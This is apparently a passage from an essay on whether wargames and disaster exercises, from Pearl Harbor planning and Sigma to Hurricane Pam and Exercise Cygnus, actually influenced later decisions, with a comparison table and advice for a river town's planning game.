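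In September 1941 the Japanese navy held tabletop games on the planned attack on Pearl Harbor, with people from the units that would carry it out. The results influenced the routes the ships took and the decision to send six aircraft carriers. The link between game and decision is unusually close in this case because the players were planning an operation a few months away.

The Sigma games on Vietnam also involved senior policymakers shortly before a major decision. In September 1964 some of President Johnson's most senior advisers saw gradual escalation fail in a game, and in March 1965 the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Claiming that they ignored the game would also require evidence, because they may have taken the warning seriously and still thought that withdrawal would be worse. The dates do show that having senior advisers take part shortly before the decision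 was not enough to change it.

By contrast, the strategist Paul Bracken claims that Proud Prophet, a secret American game held in 1983, changed policy. The secretary of defence and the country's most senior military officer took part. In Bracken's account, the game ended in a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people, and it led officials to drop ideas about limited nuclear strikes and moderate their language. The Pentagon has released only a heavily censored report of the game. Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise around the same time and Ronald Reagan's existing dislike of nuclear weapons could also explain the changes. The game may well have mattered, but there isn't enough in the public documents to show that American policy would have been different without it.

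Appleget and colleagues make a stronger claim for RAND's games about the Baltic states. RAND's report put the cost of the forces it recommended at $2.7 billion a year, and within weeks the US defence secretary asked for $3.4 billion to reinforce Europe. They conclude that the games "certainly helped inspire a major deterrence action". But a Pentagon budget takes many months to prepare, so the report is unlikely to have produced the request. Private briefings in 2014 and 2015 could have done so, but only internal budget papers would show whether they did.

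The Desert Crossing game of 1999 shows how a warning can be lost even when a powerful person believes it. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, wanted to know what would happen if an American ground attack brought down a regime. Players from the civilian and military agencies that would handle the aftermath found that agencies needed to plan together before any war began, that removing a regime might not bring stability, and that neighbouring states might exploit the disorder. Zinni ordered planning to start, but it had made little progress when he left in 2000. By the fall of Saddam Hussein in April 2003, almost nobody at the command had played the game.

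### Disasters that people had rehearsed

In July 2004, FEMA and Louisiana officials worked through Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. Perla and McGrady cite the game as one that did not seem to help FEMA respond effectively. Congressional investigators later found that a lack of money had delayed the follow-up workshops, and the plan was unfinished when Katrina arrived. FEMA had therefore begun to act on the exercise but had not completed the work. Nobody knows how much worse the response would have been without the exercise.

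Crimson Contagion came even closer to the real event. Between January and August 2019, the US health department rehearsed a flu pandemic that began in China. The exercise revealed confusion over which agency was in charge and a shortage of medical supplies that American factories could not quickly fill. It ended about four months before COVID-19 appeared. In that time, a government could have settled who was in charge but could hardly have built factories.

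The British government had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016, and the Covid-19 pandemic, but left most of the exercise's recommendations unfinished. Officials changed jobs, and preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from pandemic work. Cygnus and most of the country's pandemic plans were about flu, so completing every recommendation would have left some gaps, but extra protective equipment and hospital capacity would have been useful against either disease.

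Dougherty, a former Pentagon strategist who designs wargames, argues that exercises like these fail when their findings never reach or persuade the people in charge. An exercise can also fail to change a decision because of what happens during play. In *Urban Outbreak 2019*, a Naval War College game, some players grew argumentative when the scenario didn't match their experience, even after experts had vouched for it, and then overlooked useful resources and advice.

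### Why some exercises lead to action

The cases differ in who played, whether a decision was already due, and who had to follow up.

| Exercise | Players | Decision already due | Who had to follow up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese navy, 1941 | Officers from the attacking units | Yes, on how to attack | The same units | The results shaped the routes and the choice of six carriers |
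| Sustainable Delta Game, Hutt River | Council staff | Yes, on the last part of the scheme | The project's own team, over several years | The council adopted the method but chose the one-step plan |
| Sigma, 1964 | Officials up to cabinet level | Yes, on bombing | Unclear | The bombing went ahead |
| Desert Crossing, 1999 | People from the agencies involved | No | Zinni, who left in 2000 | The lessons were gone by 2003 |
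| Hurricane Pam, 2004 | Federal, state and local officials | No | FEMA, short of money for workshops | The plan was unfinished when Katrina struck |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Ministers and officials | No | Departments with high staff turnover | Eight of 22 recommendations complete by June 2020 |

Findings seem more likely to be used when a decision is already due, because somebody has to act on them before people forget them. This is harder with disaster exercises, since the real event may come next month or in thirty years. Without a deadline, the department usually puts its other work ahead of the follow-up. A sponsor can create a deadline by tying the findings to the next budget or the next review of the emergency plan.

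It also helps if the same people stay in post. Zinni had authority, but the planning depended on him staying in command. On the Hutt, the project team and a committee of councillors followed the work from the first designs to the vote. Each recommendation needs at least a named owner, and that owner also needs money and a successor.

Sigma met the first condition and had very senior players, so something else must have kept it from changing policy. One explanation is that a game can more easily change how people carry out a policy than whether they pursue it. Japanese officers were improving an attack they already intended to make, and council staff were looking for a better way to finish an existing scheme. The Sigma players would have had to give up a policy that many of them supported, and a game that predicts failure does not supply an alternative. If this is right, a sponsor who hopes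 to reverse a policy should have players spend part of the exercise developing another one.

Dougherty recommends inviting senior people, keeping games short enough for them to attend, building a network of players from several agencies, and sharing findings quickly, because the energy from a good game "decays quickly". The advice about speed fits the cases best. Having senior players did not ensure that Sigma influenced later decisions, and the Hutt's players were mostly staff who prepared the options from which councillors later chose. For a technical decision, such staff may be more useful to invite than senior people.

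These are famous cases, which makes ignored warnings look more common than they are. Suppose sponsors act on 40 of 100 exercises and ignore the other 60, and a tenth of the rehearsed disasters in each group then threaten to happen, four where sponsors acted and six where they did not. If acting prevents three of the four, seven disasters occur, and six of them (86%) follow an ignored warning, although sponsors ignored only 60% of the exercises. The prevented disasters, such as a pandemic that never spread because somebody had fixed the supply of masks, would not appear in the historical record.

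The river town can make its game's effect on the vote easier to trace at almost no cost. It should play a month or two before the council votes, and before the game each councillor should give the town clerk a sealed note stating which plan they favour and why. The clerk can keep a dated list of other influences, such as a letter from the insurer, a storm or a change in land prices. After the vote, somebody who did not organise the game should open the notes and interview the councillors who changed their minds, first asking why they did so without mentioning the game. If three of them describe the moment when the player acting for the insurer cancelled the town's cover, and the real insurer had not written to the town before the vote, the town has good evidence that the game changed their votes.
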